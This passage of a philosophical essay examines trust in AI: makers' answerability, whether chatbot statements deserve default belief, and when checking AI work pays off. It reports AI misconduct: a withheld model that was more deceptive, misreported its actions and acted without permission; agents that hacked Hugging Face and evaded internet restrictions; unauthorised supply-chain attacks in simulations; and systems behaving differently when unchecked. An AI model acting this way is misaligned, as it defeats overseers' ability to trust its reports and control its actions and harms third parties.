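A defender of the makers view could extend it to whoever has looked after the rope. If the rope belongs to a climbing gym, the climber may be trusting the staff to retire worn ropes. But if it is her own, she has looked after it herself, and her question is still about the rope. Nguyen thinks people also trust the ground, which no one makes or looks after. So the makers view can't explain all trust in objects. It is more convincing as an account of who should answer when a made thing fails.

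The same problem arises for AI. A firm may have connected a good model to an out-of-date customer database and given the model contradictory instructions. The firm's customers can infer very little from the developer's honesty about whether this installation works.

In another respect, the makers view fits AI better than it fits ropes. A rope maker loses control of a rope once it is sold, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep changing it. The chatbot's users therefore depend on what the company does now as well as on how it built the chatbot. Goldberg holds that people are entitled to expect news of any innovation that affects how they use an instrument, and a chatbot's users could reasonably expect the same.

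### Systems that surprise their makers

Nguyen also objects that some technologies have outgrown their makers' ability to understand or control them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, shows why this matters in science. A biologist on a large team can't repeat the statistician's work and often lacks the expertise to check it, so she has to trust the statistician not to be fraudulent or careless. Peer review reduces the risk, but it also depends on honest and thorough reviewers. Philosophers who hold this view of science usually apply it to instruments too. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who do, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

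Koskinen argues that AI breaks this arrangement. The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished processes that a person happens not to understand from processes that are too fast and complex for any human to follow. A biologist could take a course on how microscopes work, but no such course exists for many AI systems, because even their developers can't follow the processes. Koskinen's example is a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool software that identifies objects in pictures. The software reported a toaster wherever they placed the patch in a scene, and it is not entirely clear why. Koskinen concludes that if nobody fully understands an instrument, nobody can take full responsibility for it, and the biologist has no one to trust in the way she trusts the microscope's makers.

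Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on such systems if tests show that the results are consistently reliable. Koskinen answers that this justifies reliance but doesn't give scientists a responsible person to trust. I think testing does more to provide such a person than Koskinen allows. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* points out that clinical trials justified its use. The people who ran those trials could answer for them. Similarly, a laboratory head who can't say how a program classified a particular cell can still take responsibility for testing the program properly and reporting its errors honestly.

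This reply doesn't fully answer Koskinen's worry. Scientists make value judgements in their work, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. A program may in effect treat a missed tumour as no worse than a false alarm, even though nobody decided that it should. Its makers can answer for not checking for this, but they can't give reasons for a choice they never made. Koskinen agrees that the problem disappears when AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then confirm it without opaque AI, for instance by testing a proposed drug in the laboratory.

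### When too many people are responsible

Google launched DermAssist, a phone app for skin conditions, in Europe in 2021. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, only 46 of the 16,530 samples used to train the underlying model showed the darkest type of skin. Google marketed the app as a search tool, though some of its publicity may have led patients to think it could diagnose them. The app's European safety mark was a form of self-certification.

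Suppose the app had led a man with very dark skin to ignore a melanoma. The engineers could say they never meant it to replace a doctor, the marketing staff that they had called it a search tool, and the regulators that they had followed the rules. The review sensibly divides responsibility between designers, who should make clear how well a tool works for particular groups, and doctors, who should assess the evidence for it and explain its risks, but this man used the app at home without a doctor.

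Schneier says that a human is always responsible for what an AI system does. People contributed to the missed melanoma, but that doesn't mean any one of them did enough to deserve the blame. Caltagirone and colleagues concede that their account doesn't settle who is legally responsible, and adding more people to the network makes that harder to determine.

A society can settle in advance who must answer for a machine's mistakes. If it adopted Bryson's rule that developers are liable unless they can prove they took care, the man could claim against the company without first finding out which employee had made the mistake. Institutions therefore help create answerability. Where they haven't done so, the makers view shows that his complaint is fair but not whom he should send it to.

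### What would make the makers trustworthy

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but on its own it may produce only another version of Potter's employer. It also usually takes effect after the harm has happened. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust*, Schneier called for regulators who could also act beforehand. Such regulators need to be independent of the companies they oversee. A company that certifies its own skin app lacks that independence. The public still has to trust the inspectors, but inspectors who earn nothing from sales have less reason to overlook a fault.

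Duenser and Douglas point out that rules can also make it harder to judge a company's character, because people may attribute its good conduct to the rules. A company's response to bad results from its own tests is therefore especially informative. Before a release, its staff may be the only people who know about a fault, so outsiders can't punish them for ignoring it. If the company repeatedly gives up something valuable in this situation, it provides evidence about its motives that good conduct under inspection does not.

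### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, reports that the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

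Users would struggle to find these faults themselves. If a tenant's AI agent falsely reported that it had filed her appeal, she might not find out until the deadline had passed. She would depend on the developer to discover this tendency and act on it, and here OpenAI did both. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and keeping it from giving up as soon as the work gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", so OpenAI was choosing not to release a model that was better in some respects.

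An outsider could learn from this that OpenAI sometimes withholds a model because of its own tests, and roughly what was wrong with this one, but it is much harder to learn how bad the faults were. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which does not show where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. An outsider also cannot tell from one announced failure how many other models were released despite worrying results.

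The comparison with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is also reassuring only to the extent that GPT-6 Astra is itself safe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. Findings like this are valuable because they don't come from the company selling the model.

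OpenAI's motives are unclear too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. A company about to sell shares has reasons to look careful and avoid a scandal, and an agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product anyway. For Schneier, the company's motives hardly matter as long as the incentives last, but they are important to anyone who wants to know what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that some of its safety practices go beyond what the law requires and that it will continue to revise them, so the public partly depends on the company's willingness to maintain them.

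A longer record helps, and OpenAI's is mixed. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under stricter requirements. About three weeks later, another agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and tool use with its most powerful models until it added further precautions.

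Many of these incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. Cancelling a launch protects customers from a bad product, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked before any product was on sale.

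## Whether what a machine says deserves belief by default

A visitor to a town asks a woman at a bus stop whether the museum opens on Mondays. She says it doesn't, so he goes to the park instead. He knows nothing about her, but it would be odd to ask her for proof. If a chatbot had given him the same answer, the zero-trust rule for belief says he should check the museum's own notice before changing his plans. Even if he thinks well of the company behind the chatbot, he still has to decide whether to believe this particular answer. Philosophers have debated the same question about people, such as the woman at the bus stop, for more than two centuries.

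### What entitles us to believe people

In philosophy, testimony covers anything people learn from someone's say-so, in or out of court. Hardly anyone denies that we learn this way. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that even David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs besides the speaker's word.

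Hume thought that a hearer needs positive grounds for belief, which come from having found that people's reports usually match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the modern version, called reductionism. On this view, a hearer must have reasons to think the testimony reliable that do not themselves rest on testimony, and must know nothing that counts decisively against it. Elizabeth Fricker, a contemporary reductionist, thinks the hearer needs grounds for believing the particular speaker, so the visitor should at least notice whether the woman seems to be joking or guessing.

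Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. C. A. J. Coady later attacked Hume's requirement. As Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains, Coady argued that testimony is too pervasive for anyone to justify relying on it without drawing on other testimony. If the visitor defends his trust by saying that strangers' directions have usually proved right, he is relying partly on other people's word, because he has checked few directions himself and learned what a museum is from others. For Coady, testimony is a basic source of knowledge, like perception or memory, so the visitor is entitled by default to believe the woman unless he has a reason for doubt.

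The zero-trust rule demands a fresh check on every report, which makes it stricter than either Reid's theory or Hume's. Even under Hume's theory, a sailor who has found a tide table right for twenty years has positive grounds for believing tomorrow's entry without measuring the tide first. Defenders of the rule therefore have to explain why a machine's good record should count for less than a tide table's.

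### Burge and the computer's printout

Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled by default to believe what they are told, and he later extended the argument to computers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets it out in three steps: speech and writing are signs of thoughts that can be true or false, such thoughts are signs of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. The hearer doesn't have to go through these steps, or even be able to understand them, so a small child can have this entitlement too. Burge at first held that some beliefs from testimony need no support from experience. He later considered this a large mistake, because the hearer has to perceive the words, but he still denied that the hearer must infer that the speaker is reliable.

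Burge was drawn to computers by a 1977 proof in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a supercomputer check them, which took more than a month. No human could read through the result. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew the theorem partly by experiment, since they needed the premise that carefully written programs reliably produce true results.

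Burge disagreed, holding in 1998 that resources for reasoning, such as memory, "are, other things equal, to be believed". A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning carries on with her proof without first testing her memory, and her published paper contains no premise about it. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done by hand, only faster, so it was a resource of the same kind. They could accept its output unless they had reason to think the computer was faulty.

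This entitlement depends on knowing what the program is doing. Burge contrasts such a program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Other mathematicians might come to believe the genius, but only because of a long record of correct results. Duede and Davey argue that language models are like the genius because nobody can state the procedure by which a trained model gets from a question to an answer. In mathematics, a model can write out its proof in a form that a simple, well-understood program checks line by line, and mathematicians can then believe the checker, but no such program exists for checking a museum's opening hours.

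### Sounding right and being right

*A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two default entitlements in Burge's argument, one to rely on your own understanding of the words and the other to rely on the rationality of their source. A chatbot doesn't threaten the first, because a reader understands "the museum is closed on Mondays" equally well whether a person or a machine wrote it. The second is in doubt because developers train language models to produce text that resembles human writing, and such text can be false.

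A person's fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Someone who talks like a physicist usually knows some physics, because it is hard to pick up the vocabulary without learning any of the subject. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that this inference fails for chatbots, since they can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation, so readers feel they have an answer without having judged anything.

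*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts, more specifically, that training will preserve the general patterns of what people say better than it preserves who said it, where it came from and what counts against it. If so, a chatbot may repeat a claim from a scientific paper without any sign that the paper was retracted. By contrast, the visitor can ask the woman how she knows about the museum, and he will usually learn something from her answer.

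Magnus goes further and concludes that everything a chatbot produces is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without concern for whether it is true. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority on anything because it models how people talk but not the world. In Magnus's example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not consult, and a judge fined the lawyer and a colleague.

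That example is out of date. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that search for sources, compare them and go back when they conflict. Developers also reward models for factual accuracy in training. A barometer has no concern for the truth either, but its reading depends on the weather, and this kind of training makes what a chatbot says depend partly on the facts. The objection therefore removes the automatic presumption that fluent text comes from a knowledgeable source, but it doesn't establish how often the text is wrong.

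### Testimony, instrument reading or neither

A chatbot's statement may deserve belief even if it is not testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) finds three reasons why most philosophers deny that it is testimony: a machine does not intend to tell anyone anything, nobody can hold it responsible for what it says, and people cannot trust it in the full sense. Fricker calls even the recorded voice at a railway station "fake testimony", but she thinks a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated may still have good grounds for believing it.

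Some philosophers deny that what a machine says is testimony. If they are wrong, the existing disagreement about testimony extends to machines. Reid's followers will believe a machine's statement by default, while Hume's will ask for grounds. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) treats the nature of assertion as a question about the speaker, which leaves open what the hearer needs in order to believe.

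If the sentence is more like an instrument reading, the standard for believing it isn't necessarily stricter. On Goldberg's view, the father with the thermometer could rely on a well-established practice of making accurate thermometers. But a thermometer measures one quantity over a known range. A single chatbot will answer questions about museums, drug doses and Byzantine tax law, and its accuracy on one of these subjects is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

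Freiman prefers a third category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI system generates without direct human involvement and that strike the hearer much as a person's would. This describes the visitor's experience well, but feeling that one is talking to a person is no reason to believe what one hears. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, complains that coining such concepts does little to answer the questions that matter. Bell recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of the relevant similarities and differences.

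That seems the better approach. If the woman at the bus stop weren't sure about the museum, she would probably say so. Whether a chatbot would do the same matters much more to the visitor than whether it has intentions.

### Looking for positive grounds

A user who doesn't believe a chatbot by default needs other grounds for believing what it says, and Magnus thinks these are unusually hard to find. The reader of an unfamiliar website can consider who wrote it, whether it reads like the work of an expert and whether its claims are plausible. Authority and style are little help with a chatbot, for the reasons above. Checking plausibility can expose some false answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is implausible because the name includes neither Popper nor Lewis. But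 a plausible answer may still be a guess that the chatbot doesn't present as one.

Readers can also test a source on what they already know. This works with people because a person's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT could give Magnus a good account of a much-discussed argument about risk in science and then a terrible account of a closely related thesis. Readers can also consult several sources, but Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little. Marchal and colleagues describe how AI agents could make this problem worse. One agent might pick up an invented story about a company's collapse from social media and report it as news, and others might then repeat the report, so that a reader finds it in five places that all rely on the same source.

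One reader can check only so much in an afternoon, but a testing organisation can put thousands of questions to a model and count the errors. Magnus doubts that such counts mean much, because results vary with the model, the topic and the wording, and companies keep changing their models. But the accuracy of weather forecasts also varies with place and season, and meteorologists deal with this by reporting separate figures for each.

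### Reliable but easily wrong

Pritchard argues that even a very good record is not enough, because a source deserves trust only if it could not easily have gone wrong, a condition philosophers call safety. The earlier argument about the creationist schoolteacher concerned the kind of trust we have in people, but this one also covers trust in objects. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It is reliable in the sense that it usually works, but no sensible skydiver would trust it.

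Beliefs can have the same defect. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it, since she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know it if she read the result in a careful newspaper. The difference matters in practice, since most people would object if a friend tore up their ticket because of the odds.

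On this argument, generative AI is like the odds in that it is usually right, because it has learned to imitate expert answers, but can easily be wrong, as when it cites books that don't exist. It may describe one picture accurately and get another completely wrong, even though the two look the same to a person. When users point out an error, it usually concedes at once, which Pritchard takes as a sign that it was indifferent to the truth all along. So people can gain knowledge by using it and checking what it says, but not simply by trusting it.

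The quick concession is weak evidence, since a nervous witness may withdraw a true statement when a barrister frowns at her. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because if an answer could easily have been false, it hardly matters why.

More seriously, Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source. A newspaper can be a safe source of lottery results and an unsafe source of football transfer rumours. Likewise, a current chatbot probably couldn't easily have named the wrong capital of France, but it could well have given a small museum's winter hours instead of its summer ones. The argument works only for some kinds of question, and we need evidence to tell which.

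Pritchard's conclusion is also about knowledge, while default entitlement is about what a person may believe. The man in Russell's example who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time may be entitled to his belief about the time, though he doesn't know the time. A chatbot's user might be in the same position. But this doesn't help her much if she knows that chatbots often invent answers to questions like hers, because those who defend default belief withdraw it when the hearer has a reason for doubt. Reid and Hume would then give her much the same advice, and what she should believe depends on how often chatbots invent such answers.

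### Vigilance, and the signs it needs

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") proposes a position between blind trust and refusal. It accepts Nguyen's account, on which people trust a machine when they stop questioning it, but argues that they should remain vigilant, meaning ready to suspend trust when signs of error appear. Actively searching for such signs would be incompatible with trusting. We often treat strangers this way. A visitor who asks a woman at a bus stop for directions, for example, would start to doubt her if he noticed that she was holding a map of a different town.

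Believing a machine by default works only if its errors come with noticeable signs. Any parent would doubt a thermometer that showed 25°C for a living child, but a faulty one can also show a normal 37°C. An invented court case has a title, a date and a judge, just like a real one.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, want developers to build systems that show signs of deserving trust. They focus on "epistemic AI agents", which pursue questions without continuous human input and so shape the information people rely on. They propose that such an agent deserves trust if it has demonstrated competence in the relevant field, sets out its evidence and says what would prove it wrong, and behaves as an honest inquirer would, which includes admitting what it doesn't know. In their view, it needn't have beliefs or good intentions. They also suggest that interfaces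 should show whether a statement comes from a scientific consensus or a handful of blogs.

Much of this is still only planned. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to be overconfident, and that the reasoning a model displays may be a plausible explanation made up to fit an answer it had already reached. A user who took that explanation as a sign of reliability would be worse off than one who saw only the answer. It is easier to test whether a model admits ignorance, which greatly affects how many of its answers are wrong.

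### How much guessing matters

A tester can take the questions that a model can't answer correctly and count how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both this guessing rate and how many questions the model gets right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right. If it guesses on half of the other 40, it gives 20 wrong answers out of 80, so 25% of its answers are wrong. If it guesses on 4% of the 40, it gives 1.6 wrong answers out of 61.6, or about 2.6%.

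| Assumed guessing rate | Share of answers that are wrong if the model gets 60 questions in 100 right | Share of answers that are wrong if it gets 95 in 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

An error rate of 25% is surely a reason for doubt by Reid's standard as well as Hume's. At 2.6%, a reader who believed every answer would be wrong about one time in 38, and many human informants are wrong more often.

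The result depends just as much on how difficult the questions are. Suppose a model that guesses half the time when it doesn't know the answer moves to an easier subject, where it gets 95 questions out of 100 right. It now gives 2.5 wrong answers out of 97.5, again about 2.6%. On these assumptions, its answers are as believable as those of a more cautious model on a harder subject.

Counting wrong answers doesn't measure what Pritchard calls safety, because a right answer can be a lucky one that could easily have been wrong. A tester could come closer by asking each question several times, in slightly different words. Suppose a model gives the right answer 97% of the time on a single try, but gets only 86% of the questions right on every try. Then roughly one correct answer in nine is to a question the model gets wrong on another try.

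A model could answer about 86% of questions correctly on all five tries for either of two reasons. It might have an independent 3% chance of error on every try, so that every answer carries a small risk. Or it might be reliable on most questions and unreliable on about one in seven, in which case most of its answers would be safe. The tester could distinguish these cases by checking whether the errors were scattered across all the questions or recurred on the same ones.

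If a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question, as Magnus says, asking again in different words may be more useful than Magnus allows. A user who gets a different answer the second time has found the kind of sign that a vigilant person looks for. An answer that stays the same may still be false, since a model can repeat a mistake.

### All machines, or some systems on some subjects

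None of this supports withholding default belief from every machine. People know what a pocket calculator is doing when it adds, so Burge's entitlement covers it, and Goldberg's covers a station clock. The evidence against default belief concerns language models, and a single policy would suit even them badly. In the worked example, two models with equal knowledge give wrong answers 25% and 2.6% of the time, only because the first guesses more readily. A person who gave both the same credence would believe the first far too much or the second far too little.

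Even a single model should be judged separately on each subject, because its errors vary between them. Marchal and colleagues therefore recommend agreed thresholds of competence for each domain, which a system would have to meet before being widely deployed. Once a system has a good record on one kind of question, its users have the positive grounds that Hume asked for and can believe its answers to such questions without checking each one. Computational reliabilism, which bases belief in a program's output on the program's tested reliability, would also allow this. These grounds weaken when the company changes the model, and they don't extend to new subjects.

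A defender of zero trust could reply that users often can't tell how reliable a chatbot is on the kind of question they are asking. The visitor doesn't know whether the chatbot gets the museum's hours right 95% of the time or 60%. This is a good argument for not believing a general-purpose chatbot by default, especially a new one. The argument is much weaker for a system that answers only one kind of question, such as a program that reads mammograms, if someone has tested its accuracy and its users know the results.

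Belief also needs stronger grounds when more is at stake. If the chatbot has a decent record on opening hours, the visitor can reasonably trust its answer and go to the park, since at worst he misses a museum. A nurse who asks the same chatbot for the dose of a drug should look it up, even if the chatbot's record on drugs is equally good.

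## When checking a machine is worth its cost

The nurse who looks up the dose and the visitor who takes the chatbot's word about the museum both weigh the effort of checking against the harm it is likely to prevent. People can use the same comparison to test the rule "always verify", which gives the right advice in some cases and the wrong advice in others.

### A rule for checking

Suppose an accountant uses an AI system to fill in tax returns. Two returns in a hundred contain a serious error, each error costs $5,000, and checking catches 70% of errors. A thousand returns will contain about 20 errors, which would cost $100,000 if nobody checked. Checking every return would catch about 14 of those errors and save $70,000, so each check is worth up to $70.

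In general, let *p* be the chance of a serious error, *L* the loss it causes, *d* the share of errors that a check catches and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*c* < *d* × *p* × *L*.

If the system also sorts expense claims, where an error costs only $50, a check is worth 70 cents, or 42 seconds of the accountant's time at $60 an hour. Spending five minutes on each claim would cost the firm $5 to save 70 cents.

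Under this rule, a 2% chance of losing $5,000 counts as a $100 loss, which is reasonable for a firm that files thousands of returns. The rule works poorly for losses that nobody can recover from, such as a death or a bankruptcy, because most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid them. The accountant could allow for this by raising *L*, but she would have to decide by how much.

### When not to delegate

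Even a worthwhile check lets some errors through. If the accountant's check costs $40 and the errors she misses cost an average of $30 per return, delegating costs her $70 per return. Doing the return herself might take $200 worth of her time, and if she makes a serious error in one return in 500, her own mistakes add an average of $10, for a total of $210. She should therefore delegate and check.

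The answer changes for a large company's return, where an error would cost $500,000. Delegating with a check now costs $3,040 on average, nearly all of it from missed errors, while doing the work herself costs $1,200. As the stakes rise, her time matters less, and the choice depends more on whether she makes fewer errors than get past the check, which here is 0.6% of returns. But an accountant who made serious errors in 1% of returns should still delegate these returns and check them.

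### Machines that behave differently when unchecked

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but it may depend on whether anyone checks. A clerk may work more carefully on days when the boss inspects. Some AI systems can recognise tests, and a system that can tell which work someone will check could behave like the clerk. Suppose it makes serious errors in 0.1% of the returns it expects someone to check and in 5% of the others. An accountant who checks every return in January will measure 0.1%, calculate that a check is worth only $3.50, and stop checking, after which the error rate will rise to 5%.

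Unannounced spot checks avoid this problem because they sample work the system does without any sign of whether it will be checked. Checking one return in ten at random, at $40 per check, costs an average of $4 per return. If 150 random checks find nothing, the accountant can be about 95% confident that such checks would find errors in fewer than 2% of returns. Since the checks miss three in ten errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%.

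Random checks measure a machine's error rate. They also deter a human clerk, who is afraid of being caught, but whether they deter a machine depends on how its makers trained it. Random checks are much less useful against a rare disaster. If one payment in 10,000 could ruin the firm, checking one payment in ten will probably miss it, so the firm needs to check every large payment.

### How many errors people catch

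The assumption that a check catches 70% of errors was only an illustration. When people do the checking, the real figure is often lower.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages probably understate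 the harm from bad advice, since the second group also had good advice in half its cases.

A simulation of primary care comes closer to measuring *d*. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors adopted a wrong AI diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases, so they avoided the error in only 43%. At that rate, checking the accountant's $5,000 return would be worth $43 instead of $70. But doctors without the assistant made the same mistakes in 40.4% of cases, and the difference could be due to chance, so some of these cases may have been hard to diagnose with or without it.

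The most alarming figures come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. No hospital would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't transfer directly to practice. They do show that experience reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

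Cardiologists did much better in a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and usually caught them. Doctors working with the model also made fewer errors. But the 6.5% includes only hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so it leaves out any that they all missed.

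Some of AMIE's inventions were easy to spot, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to corroborate. That is a problem for the rule, because it means *d* tends to fall as *c* rises.

One way to raise *d* is to tell people where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A cheap, imperfect check by machines can therefore make a costly human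 check more effective, as long as the machines don't all miss the same errors.

### A cheap check that lawyers skipped

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). More than 800 involve lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models for the decline, and doesn't think the problem is a major one.

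We can't calculate *p* from the database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without errors. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations and, with a few exceptions, includes only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so errors that nobody noticed are missing.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but the review either missed the fake cases or introduced them. He never checked the 60 citations himself, which would have taken an hour at a minute each. After he filed more false citations despite a warning, the judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

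Much of that loss fell on the client. People who bear only part of the loss from an error will check less than the rule recommends, and penalties can correct this by shifting more of the loss to them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-written briefs because courts have increased the penalties for not checking. Scientists seldom face a comparable penalty for a bad reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were made up. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

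Other legal errors are much harder to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Hicks explains that a free online lookup exposes an invented case, but only a careful reading reveals that a real case doesn't support the point. Only a lawyer who knows the client can spot an argument that subtly damages the client's position. A single brief therefore needs several checks, each with its own *c* and *d*.

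People without lawyers are the least able to make the harder checks. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can't easily find out whether a legal argument is any good. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal problems. Most mention no check, though some of these people may have checked without saying so.

### Does checking cancel the savings?

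*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more time lawyers save by using AI, the more they need to verify its work, so the net benefit is often negligible. In an article for the University of Auckland, Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the claim rests on no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers can use AI for some parts of a case and not others.

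The paradox holds when checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. This may be true of a legal argument, which a lawyer has to think through anyway before she can vouch for it. The paradox doesn't hold for a list of citations, because software can quickly confirm that the cases exist, and reading ten cases takes much less time than searching thousands to find them.

The value of a check also depends on how often the machine is wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which specialised legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Even if each error cost only $500, a check that caught 70% of them would be worth $60 to $115 per answer, which may be more than the tool saved. The same check on a tool that made a tenth as many errors would be worth only $6 to $12 per answer.

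Software developers report that AI still saves them some time after they check its work. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) surveyed 44 practitioners, of whom 54.5% said that AI saved them at least four hours a week. About half said that experts reviewed each output individually, and 36.4% said that repeated attempts with AI created extra reviewing. The survey is small and records people's impressions. Developers can also run automatic tests on code, which lawyers can't do with an argument.

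### When the checker overrules a correct answer

Checking a machine can also do harm, because the person checking may reject a correct answer. The rule so far does not account for this.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw an AI system's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the system in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they then accepted its recommendation, they were right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 31.7% of the time, and even professors of otology were right in only 42.3% of their rejections. The clinicians may have rejected advice mostly in hard cases, where the system was also more likely to be wrong. Still, the advice helped far more often than it hurt, as clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing it and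 abandoned 46 correct diagnoses.

Examiners did worse in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They disregarded the AI's correct advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases, and they used correct advice to fix a wrong diagnosis in only about 8%.

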